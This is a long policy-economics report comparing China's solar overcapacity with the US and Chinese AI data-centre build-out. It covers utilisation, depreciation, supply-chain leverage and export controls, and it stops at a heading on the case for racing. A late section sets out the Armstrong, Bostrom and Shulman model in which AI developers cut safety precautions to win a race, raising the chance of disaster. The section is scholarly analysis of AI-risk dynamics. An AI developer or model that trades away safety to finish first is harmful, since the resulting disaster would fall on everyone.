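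*警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that a Tencent Cloud manager also put average utilisation at under 30%. He explained that chips in Chinese AI centres have work about half the time and deliver about 60% of their rated speed while working, which multiplies to about 30%. So about half of the capacity is idle, not 70%. Even good operators fall well short of the rated speed. Meta, for example, got about 40% of its chips' theoretical maximum when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

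The 80% figure is the least reliable. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that a recent version of it mixes ordinary data centres with AI ones. The article lists five things that people mean by utilisation:

- how many racks contain servers
- how many of those servers are switched on
- how hard the chips are working
- how much of their work contributes to training a model
- how much of the capacity earns money

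A centre can do well on the first measure and badly on the last.

Utilisation also varies widely between operators. Leading computing platforms use 90% to 95% of their capacity, and Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the company's cloud chips are idle. Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy in older buildings designed for many small tenants but a shortage of space for AI, and they reject the common belief that China's data centres are empty. The figure of 20% to 30% still seems about right for many local-government centres in late 2026, but it is far too low for the companies that train China's best models.

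Spare centres can't easily relieve the shortage. Some are too far from customers. Many local governments built centres for training models just before demand shifted towards running them, according to Asia Times. A network-company executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) says training needs large linked clusters, while running models takes smaller groups of chips. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) also blames incompatible software. Some centres also have few chips. One park in western China built a hall for 100,000 Chinese chips and had filled less than 20% of it.

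Data-centre operators are losing money on unused space. Sinnet added more racks in 2025 than in any previous year, filled about 60% of its total, and lost 759 million yuan.

Beijing responded in 2025 by banning local governments from small computing projects and asking larger ones to show that they had customers. It also plans a national cloud service to sell spare capacity. These measures have not stopped local governments from competing for data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan to build a 100-billion-yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town. That project and the two-trillion-yuan national plan suggest that Beijing wants fewer small centres but more computing overall. In solar, Beijing similarly made new factories harder to finance but did not give up on growth.

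### America's exposure

American companies have taken on obligations that will outlast the current boom. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years, energy contracts and some items unrelated to AI. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta has turned negative.

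Commitments are riskier than spending plans. Meta can cancel next year's server orders if demand disappoints, but it can't easily get out of a lease it has already signed. The companies are also committing for decades to buildings whose most expensive equipment lasts only a few years.

The big cloud companies don't report their AI revenue separately, so it is hard to compare with their spending. As a rough calculation, if 70% of the four companies' planned $740 billion for 2026 goes on equipment that lasts five years and 30% on buildings that last fifteen, the assets would lose about $118 billion of value a year. If the companies spent as much every year for five years, the yearly loss would reach nearly $600 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $67 billion a year. OpenAI, other cloud customers and better-targeted advertising bring in more, and some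 of the spending is not for AI, but revenue would still have to grow several times over to cover that loss.

Storm argues the AI build-out will never pay off. Writing in late 2025, he pointed out that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it and that AI use at large American companies was falling. Anthropic's rapid growth since then has weakened that argument. His warning about debt has held up better, because borrowing and leases have kept growing while the chips still lose value quickly.

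*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by economists at the Bank of Italy, is more optimistic. It calculates that new AI data centres could soon add about as much to American GDP by selling services as their construction has added. It also finds that existing centres are busy and can earn back their cost quickly. But the calculation assumes that prices and utilisation stay at current levels, and a crash would lower both.

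Shareholders would take the first losses. Many of them are ordinary pension savers, because seven technology companies made up about 37% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in late 2025. Alphabet and Microsoft could use income from their older businesses to cover large losses. CoreWeave has no comparable business, so its lenders are at greater risk. Jason Ma reports that Gary Marcus thinks the government might rescue AI companies if the damage spread to banks and pension funds.

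Losses in China spread less visibly because state banks can extend a weak company's loans and local governments can keep supporting it. This makes a sudden crash less likely, but it lets unprofitable companies keep building for longer. Pettis expects households to cover much of the losses through low interest on their savings and slow wage growth.

### What would survive a crash

Solar farms last far longer than AI servers. Manufacturers commonly guarantee a panel's output for 25 to 30 years. Storm puts the useful life of servers at three to five years, and in 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft assumed six years in their accounts.

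The table shows how much value would be left if two investors each spent $100 billion, one on solar farms and the other on AI servers. It assumes that an asset loses the same amount of value every year. The last row adds the buildings, cooling and electrical gear the servers would need. These would cost about $43 billion, based on the ratio in the earlier one-gigawatt example, and last fifteen years.

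| Asset | Assumed life | Value lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn of solar farms | 30 years | $3.3bn | $90bn | $83bn | $67bn |
| $100bn of solar farms | 25 years | $4.0bn | $88bn | $80bn | $60bn |
| $100bn of AI servers | 6 years | $16.7bn | $50bn | $17bn | $0 |
| $100bn of AI servers | 5 years | $20.0bn | $40bn | $0 | $0 |
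| $100bn of AI servers | 3 years | $33.3bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $43bn of data-centre buildings and equipment | 15 years | $2.9bn | $34bn | $29bn | $14bn |

The servers lose value four to ten times as fast as the solar farms. Five years after a crash, the solar farms would still have most of their working lives left, while the servers would be worth little or nothing.

The buildings would keep some value, although Storm notes that newer chips need so much power and cooling that older data centres may not be able to run them. The table leaves out grid connections because their value depends on how long the next customer would have to wait for one. In Northern Virginia, where the wait can be seven years, a connection might be worth more than the building. A factory or another data centre could use the connection even if the first owner went bankrupt.

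The comparison makes China look better than it should, because China's biggest mistake was building too many solar factories, not solar farms. A factory can become outdated within a few years when a better cell design appears, as many Chinese manufacturers are now finding, though the panels it has already made will still produce electricity for decades.

Some of China's idle data centres may also become useful, and Sixth Tone argues that they aren't necessarily a sunk cost. An empty hall with a power connection could be filled quickly if China obtained more chips, but a hall full of outdated chips would be worth much less.

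Optimists about American AI reply that old chips can stay useful for longer than three to six years. A company short of compute will rent an old chip if it can't get a new one. In the one-gigawatt example, electricity made up 9% of the yearly cost, so an owner that had been breaking even could lose about 90% of its income before it made sense to switch the chips off.

But that depends on whether chips or power are scarce. Operators keep using old chips when new ones are hard to get, but a shortage of power leads them to replace old chips with more efficient ones. If a new chip does three times as much work with the same electricity, a site that can't get more power loses two-thirds of its possible output by keeping its old chips.

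A crash would also end the shortage that makes old chips valuable. The chips might run for years afterwards, but they would earn far too little to repay the loans that paid for them. A longer working life would help whoever bought the chips cheaply after a bankruptcy, and those buyers' customers.

### Who gains

Buyers of solar panels have gained most from China's overbuilding. LONGi lost 4.7 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 while shipping 48.6 gigawatts of panels, a loss of about 58 yuan, or a little under $9, for each 600-watt panel. Some of the loss came from LONGi's other products, so this only roughly measures how much its investors and lenders are subsidising its customers. Many of those customers are abroad, so Chinese savers are helping to pay for other countries' electricity.

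Users of AI gain in a similar way when developers cut prices to win customers. Leia Wang suggests that Beijing has done little to stop overcapacity in AI because low prices help the technology spread.

American overbuilding would also help users outside America. Chinese companies already rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If a crash made those chips cheap to rent, Chinese developers could benefit from American investors' losses unless the US government stopped them.

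Cheap AI is less durable than cheap solar power, because someone has to replace the servers every few years. After a crash, AI prices could rise again as old chips failed and investors refused to pay for new ones. But models don't wear out, so anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it, and better software could make it cheaper to run on the remaining chips.

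## How far each country depends on the other's supplies

American data centres use Chinese batteries, transformers and refined minerals, while Chinese AI uses chips, memory and chipmaking machines from America and its allies. Each government can therefore slow the other's build-out by withholding exports, and both have tried. China's controls can cause shortages within weeks, while America's take longer to have an effect but are harder to work around. This is because advanced chips are much harder to make than transformers or battery materials.

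### What American data centres import

AI-related products rose from 15% of American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026). Waugh had a language model sort more than 18,000 customs codes by their relevance to data centres. The 645 most relevant codes include general goods such as refined copper, so some of these imports went to other uses.

Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of the total. Mainland China supplied less than 10%, behind Vietnam and Thailand, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the Minneapolis Fed's summary of the research.

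Customs records hide part of America's dependence on Taiwan and South Korea because they show where a product was last assembled. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) note in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that Mexico mostly assembles hardware for the American market and gets much of it from Taiwan. Two of the three main makers of memory chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, but their chips often reach America inside servers assembled in other countries. Taiwan depends on the trade too, since its exports of servers, graphics cards and parts to the United States reached about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

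The table shows shares of American imports by value in 2025, except for the cooling figure, which covers 2024 and 2025. Most of the figures come from census data in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. The coalition campaigns for tariffs, but its totals broadly agree with Waugh's. The cooling figure comes from México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), which uses Waugh's data.

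| Product | China's share in 2020 | China's share in 2025 | Other large suppliers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computers | 51% | 4% | Mexico 36%, Taiwan 34%, Vietnam 14% |
| Transformers | 27% | 10% | Mexico 18%, Thailand 9% |
| Switchgear, which distributes power within a site | 14% | 6% | Mexico 40%, Canada 9% |
| Cooling equipment | – | – | Mexico 35% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 44% | 59% | – |

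Batteries are the clear exception. China's share was higher in 2025 than in 2020, though down from a peak of 71% in 2023. Estimates vary, and ESS News' *BloombergNEF confirms record US energy storage additions in 2025* gives only 40% for 2025. S&P Global puts China's share at 66.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 60.3% in the first but down from 77% a year earlier. S&P's figures appear to be based on weight, which would give cheap, heavy batteries more influence than they would have in figures based on value.

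The transformer figure also combines small units with the very large ones that connect data centres and power plants to the grid, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* cites Bloomberg figures that put China's share near 30% in some categories of transformers and switchgear. American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

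Some Chinese transformers may also reach America through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam and Vietnamese transformer exports to America each rose by about $1.5 billion. The coalition treats the matching increases as a sign of rerouting, although they don't prove that the same transformers were shipped on to America.

Buying batteries from another country doesn't always remove the need for Chinese materials. Chinese companies make 99% of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for grid storage. America has less than 1% of the world's lithium-processing capacity and less than 3% of its nickel-processing capacity, according to CSIS's *A New Phase for the U.S. Battery Industry*. Canary Media reports that LG plans to have 50 gigawatt-hours of annual cell capacity in North America by the end of 2026, but American cell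 factories still import their most valuable materials, mostly from China.

### Security against speed

Congress has tried to reduce this dependence through the tax credit for American manufacturers. Since 2026, a battery component has qualified only if enough of its content comes from suppliers other than "prohibited foreign entities", which include companies under Chinese control. According to Rhodium Group, the minimum share is 60% in 2026 and rises to 85% by 2030, measured by the value of the content that counts towards the test.

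A cell maker might pass the 60% test while still buying its cathode material in China. The 85% test will be much harder to pass unless someone builds large cathode plants outside China. Manufacturers must also trace their suppliers' ownership, and the Treasury was slow to explain how to do it. The rule rewards companies for leaving Chinese supply chains, but a company that can't leave in time loses the credit that made its American factory worthwhile.

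American companies can also license the technology, though Beijing can now restrict such deals. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a Kentucky factory to make lithium iron phosphate batteries under licence from CATL. Chinese solar companies once caught up in much the same way.

Washington has gone further on grid equipment. In August 2026 President Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, an order aimed at foreign equipment that could expose the grid to sabotage. According to Utility Dive, the order covers transformers, batteries, inverters and their software, and lets the energy secretary set conditions on the use of equipment already installed.

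The US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment will probably worsen America's shortage of power transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that supply was already 15% below demand in 2026. Utilities had mostly avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier ban, but data-centre developers had turned to them to avoid long waits. It was still unclear whether the order would apply to equipment that serves only a data centre.

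Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of building a data centre, but the site can't open without it. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, each month of delay wasted about $670 million of the useful life of the equipment and building. A developer would therefore pay several times the normal price for a transformer that arrived six months sooner, whoever made it. The US government has accepted the same reasoning for computers. Waugh calculates that tariffs on AI-related imports averaged 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, mainly because of exemptions.

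In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, published by Carnegie Mellon University, Krejsa proposes a compromise in which America would accept Chinese dominance in simple, standard components and concentrate on replacing equipment that runs on software and could disrupt the whole grid. America would then tolerate a basic Chinese transformer more readily than an internet-connected Chinese inverter. The compromise would do less about batteries, which Krejsa considers important to replace, but America has few other sources of the materials for them.

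### What Chinese AI needs from abroad

The best AI chips available to Chinese companies are still foreign. Nvidia designs most of them in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, so a lack of memory can hold back a Chinese company even if it designs a good processor.

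China's deepest dependence is on foreign chipmaking machines. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The Information has reported that China is now mass-producing its own DUV machines. This would protect its factories if they lost access to foreign DUV machines, but they would still lack EUV.

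In October 2022, the United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory. Policy on finished chips has since changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but not of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

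In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler later pressed staff to approve sales faster.

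Beijing has limited Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. In 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering some of them. In August 2026 regulators let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s, case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. That would let the companies use Nvidia's chips abroad while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers kept more of the orders at home.

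Nvidia stopped all AI chip sales to China in November, even though it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This weakens forecasts, such as the one Scott Alexander cites, that direct sales would cut America's advantage in new compute to about two to one, because those forecasts depended on China buying all the chips it could get.

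Smuggling makes China's supply of AI chips uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Neither helps China make its own chips, and a government can stop Chinese customers from renting chips more easily than it can recover smuggled ones.

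### China's controls on minerals and batteries

China has both threatened to use its control of minerals and done so. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America. Gallium and germanium go into chips and optical equipment, and antimony goes into the lead-acid batteries that provide most backup power for telecommunications and many data centres.

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and electronics. Magnet shortages halted some car production within weeks. In July China restricted exports of the technology for making lithium iron phosphate battery cathodes, so a foreign company may be able to buy the cathode material but not the technology to make it.

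China announced its widest controls in October 2025. They added five more rare earths, some processing equipment and some battery and graphite products, and applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. America had long used the same method to stop foreign factories from selling certain chips to China. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, and America paused a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to many more Chinese subsidiaries.

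The two governments have since extended the truce, but only briefly. The table shows where China's main controls stood in early December 2026.

| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for America | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, since April 2025 | In force |
| Limits on battery-cathode technology, since July 2025 | No suspension announced |
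| October 2025 controls on rare earths and batteries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The suspension dates come from Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licence requirements still apply. These cover dysprosium and terbium, which are needed to make the strongest magnets, so Beijing has one control in force during the truce and could quickly restore several others.

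### What happens when shipments stop

Solar panels and AI chips both keep working after their supplier stops selling, but chips need replacing sooner. If panels lasted 30 years and chips five, a country whose stocks of both were spread evenly across ages would lose 10% of its panels and 60% of its chips after three years without imports. Meanwhile, its rivals would be buying newer chips and training larger models.

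| Supply that stops | What keeps working | What suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Installed panels, for decades | New solar farms |
| Large transformers | Installed transformers, for decades | New data centres and power plants |
| Refined minerals and cathode material | Installed batteries, for years | Battery factories, once their stocks run out |
| Battery-making machinery | Existing factories | New factories and new battery designs |
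| AI chips and memory | Installed chips, for several years | Expansion and the next generation of models |
| Chipmaking machines | Existing factories, if they can get parts and repairs | Production of more advanced chips |

Minerals give China its quickest leverage, since a factory may hold only a few months' supply. But mines and refineries use known methods, so other countries can build them if they accept the time, cost and pollution. America's leverage is slower but more durable, because nobody outside ASML's supply chain has mass-produced EUV machines. That leverage also depends on continued cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

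Using either kind of leverage costs the seller money. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar loss on unsold H20 chips. The coalition cites a bank estimate that Chinese makers of storage batteries earn profit margins three to five times as high abroad as at home. A ban would therefore take away some of their most profitable customers.

Inverters complicate the comparison because the supplier may be able to access them remotely after the sale. In *Electrostates, Petrostates, and National Security*, Gocke and Deeks (2026) describe reports that American officials found undisclosed communication devices in Chinese inverters. They also cite a Reuters report that someone in China disabled inverters in America and elsewhere in November 2024. That incident led to a dispute between two inverter companies, so it is better evidence that remote shutdown is possible than that Beijing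 ordered one. If Beijing could shut down inverters on a large scale, installed solar equipment would give it leverage even over a country that needed no more panels.

### The 2026 Gulf crisis as a test

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and the war soon closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in America, whose terminals were already exporting as much gas as they could.

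Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged the risk to Asian chip factories to be low, even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many months. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, but TSMC spent only about $3 billion on power in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimated electricity prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production. Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers of helium.

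It described a greater danger to data centres in the Gulf, some of which Iran had attacked, and to Gulf investment in AI. That investment was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, a significant sum but small compared with the American companies' own spending.

Epoch AI, writing on 9 April, a day after a ceasefire, called its conclusions tentative. Two weeks later, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) expressed more concern about chipmakers' supplies. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* had also pointed to bromine, another Gulf export used in chipmaking. The later spending figures fit Epoch AI's view better. Axios put the hyperscalers' commitments at roughly $650 billion in April, and by October four companies alone planned about $740 billion. Spending plans don't prove that every chip arrived on time, but these give no sign of a supply shortage.

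The energy crisis may have helped Chinese solar manufacturers. China exported a record 68 gigawatts of panels in March, twice as much as in February and more than Spain's total solar capacity. Ma thinks the crisis probably caused a one-off jump in demand. But the war doesn't explain the whole increase, because exporters also had a strong reason to ship before 1 April, when China was due to end export tax rebates on solar products.

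At a capacity factor of 15%, those panels would produce about 90 terawatt-hours a year. Their new owners will keep getting that electricity even if China never sells them another panel, whereas a gas plant needs fuel every day. China could meet the sudden demand because it had many underused factories. The chip industry has no comparable spare capacity, so a long interruption of supplies from Taiwan would damage AI far more than the closure of Hormuz did.

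### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Jin and colleagues offer some support for Graylin and Chan's view that American controls have hastened China's self-sufficiency. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model software to work on. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to America. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also paid more attention to methods that save compute. These are associations, and excitement about language models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could explain part of them.

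Some evidence also supports Alexander's reply that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad controls, and in 2026 Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. Controls probably made Chinese customers more willing to try domestic chips, but a return to free trade would not have made Beijing content to rely on Nvidia.

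Much of the disagreement comes from treating self-sufficiency and total supply as the same thing. Suppose a country buys 100 chips a year, all of them foreign. Controls then cut its imports to 10, and its own factories respond by making 20. The country is much more self-sufficient, since two-thirds of its chips are now domestic, but it has 70% fewer chips. China's position in 2026 is similar, though less extreme because of smuggling, renting and old stocks. Chinese chipmakers are taking over their home market while making far fewer AI chips than America.

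By blocking finished chips, American controls have given Huawei customers while it learns. This protection might still help Huawei later, as China's approved list of battery makers helped CATL. But CATL could buy good machinery and materials, whereas Huawei's suppliers lack EUV machines and enough advanced memory. The controls on machines and memory limit how many customers Chinese chipmakers can serve. Selling China the machines while withholding the chips would therefore be the surest way to speed up its self-sufficiency.

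China faces the same problem with minerals, because each new export restriction gives foreign buyers a reason to pay more for another source. Its surplus capacity protects its position better than a ban does, by keeping prices so low that few investors will pay for refineries elsewhere. With help from tariffs and tax credits, American production of storage-battery cells grew from nothing in 2024 to about 20 gigawatt-hours a year by early 2026, but the cathode material in them was still overwhelmingly Chinese.

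## Whether the spending is a race, and of what kind

In a race, in the strict sense, each side invests more because the other does, and each cares about its rank as well as how much it has. America and China can each slow the other's build-out, but that doesn't show that either is building because of the other. Both could be investing simply because they expect AI or solar power to be profitable.

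A country that installs more solar panels because a rival's factories have made them cheaper meets only the first condition. It is responding to the rival, but it doesn't mind if the rival installs more. A country that wants to be first but would spend the same amount whatever its rival did meets only the second. To test for the two conditions, one can ask how much a country would have invested if its rival had invested nothing, and whether it would accept having less in return for being ahead.

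### Solar panels: a race inside China

China's solar build-out hardly meets either condition at the national level. German buyers created much of the early demand, city officials wanted factories for the growth they would bring, and Beijing later supported installation at home when foreign orders fell. Energy security mattered too, especially for electric cars, because China imports most of its oil. None of these reasons depended on how much America or Germany was spending on factories.

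The clearest race was among Chinese cities and provinces. Officials compete for a limited number of senior posts, so when one city subsidised a factory, officials elsewhere had a reason to do the same.

America joined the race against China later. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was partly a response to China's dominance, and its content rules were meant to shift production away from Chinese companies. But those companies were competing mostly with one another, and China's factory investment peaked in 2023 and then collapsed because of overcapacity at home.

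### Who is racing whom in AI

American AI companies meet both conditions, mainly in relation to one another. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes an "outright race" among a handful of them for market share and investors' money. OpenAI threatens Google's search business more than any Chinese company does. The four biggest American spenders also plan to invest several times as much as their Chinese peers, so they could spend much less if they only wanted to match China. Wanting a wide lead might explain part of the difference, but not why each company builds its own data centres to compete with the others.

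According to Graylin, Chinese AI companies also compete with each other far more than they coordinate, and each publishes its models for its own commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted to attract developers. Neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved until its models became famous in January 2025.

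The two governments are harder to classify. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about uses such as manufacturing and healthcare than about AGI. But Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips with the Manhattan Project. Chan thinks American restrictions made that effort urgent, starting when the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023.

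Rank matters to Beijing. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China has shifted the balance between promoting AI and controlling it as its view of its relative strength has changed. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects public attitudes to the "Century of Humiliation", the period of foreign domination that began with the Opium Wars. American commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled those wars. But fear of falling behind does not by itself show that China is trying to reach AGI first.

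So there are several races. Companies within each country are racing one another, the US government is racing China over AI in general, and the Chinese government is racing America most clearly over chips. An agreement between the two governments would not end the race between Google and OpenAI, although either government could regulate its own companies.

### Two versions of the same game

How a country should respond to a rival's investment depends on whether that investment helps or hurts it. Suppose countries A and B each choose to build or hold back, and each scores 0 if both hold back.

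In the first version, a country that builds gains 2 on net, and the other country gains 3 because equipment becomes cheaper. This resembles the solar market.

In the second version, building still adds 2 to a country's own score, but each country that builds creates a danger that lowers both countries' scores by 3. A country that holds back while the other builds loses another 6 because it is less secure. The last column of the table adds 4 to the score of a country that builds alone, to represent the value of being ahead. The numbers are invented, and the table shows only A's score because B's position is the same.

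| A's choice | B's choice | Cheaper equipment | Shared danger, lead worth 0 | Shared danger, lead worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Hold back | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Hold back | Build | 3 | −9 | −9 |
| Build | Build | 5 | −4 | −4 |

With cheaper equipment, A scores 2 more by building, whatever B does. An agreement to hold back would lower each country's score by 5. The real solar market was even less like a race, because Chinese factories also reduced the profits of factories elsewhere. If that effect lowered A's score by 3, A would score only 2 by building alongside B, but 3 by holding back and buying B's panels. Many countries did roughly that. However, the scores leave out lost jobs and the risk of depending on a supplier.

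If the danger is shared and being ahead has no value, A does best by copying B. Both countries would rather both hold back than both build, and neither would break an agreement if it trusted the other to keep it. This is the stag hunt that Graylin uses to describe AI.

When a lead is worth 4, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. The same is true for B, so both countries build and end up with −4, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is no longer enough, because a country that breaks it while the other holds back gains 3. The second version changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma once a lead is worth more than 1. What kind of agreement could work therefore depends on how much AGI would give its first owner, which is disputed.

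Graylin objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes the players meet once and cannot communicate, whereas America and China can watch each other for years. Suppose they play the last version every year, and one breach ends their restraint for good. A country that cheats gains 3 in the first year and then loses 4 in every later year. If it values each year's result at δ times the previous year's, keeping the agreement pays when:

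3 ≤ 4 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or δ ≥ 3/7

For restraint to hold, the country therefore has to value next year at least 43% as much as this year. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the figure rises to 65%, so inspections that catch cheating sooner make restraint easier to sustain. But if one year's lead could become permanent, a country that cheated would escape the consequences in later years, and the prospect of repeated dealings would do little to deter it.

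### Cutting safety to finish first

In those examples, building creates a fixed danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest in which the competitors choose how much danger to create. They wrote it for AI, long before the current boom, and make these assumptions:

- There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
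- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. The team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

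*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
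| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity make disaster more likely. So does knowing more about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader cuts safety just enough that the second team gives up trying to overtake it. That happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so close contests are the most dangerous. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

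There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

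Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The result about close contests can also support America's wish to stay well ahead of China, but measures that widen the lead may not make anyone safer if they also increase enmity.

The model is a limited guide to the AI build-out. Its teams receive their capability by luck instead of paying for it, so the results don't show whether companies spend too much. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a company in second or third place could too. Safety measures also differ in how much they slow a developer. If they slow it by only the 1% or 2% that Scott Alexander suggests, the temptation to skip them is weak. Delaying new models for months would be a much bigger setback.

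The solar industry has no close equivalent to this danger. A manufacturer that rushes may sell poor panels, but its mistakes don't destroy its rivals or their countries. A company that perfects a cell a year after its rivals can still sell it.

The solar industry has caused serious harm in other ways. Human-rights researchers and several governments allege that factories in Xinjiang, a western region that made nearly half of the world's polysilicon around 2020, have used the forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. The Chinese government denies this. Since June 2022, American law has barred goods from Xinjiang unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labour. Polysilicon plants also use a lot of electricity, much of it from coal, although within a year or two a panel usually generates more energy than it took to make.

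Price competition probably made both problems worse by giving solar companies a reason to cut corners, since cheap labour and coal power helped them undercut their rivals. But the harm fell on workers, neighbours and the climate, regardless of who finished first.

### The case for racing

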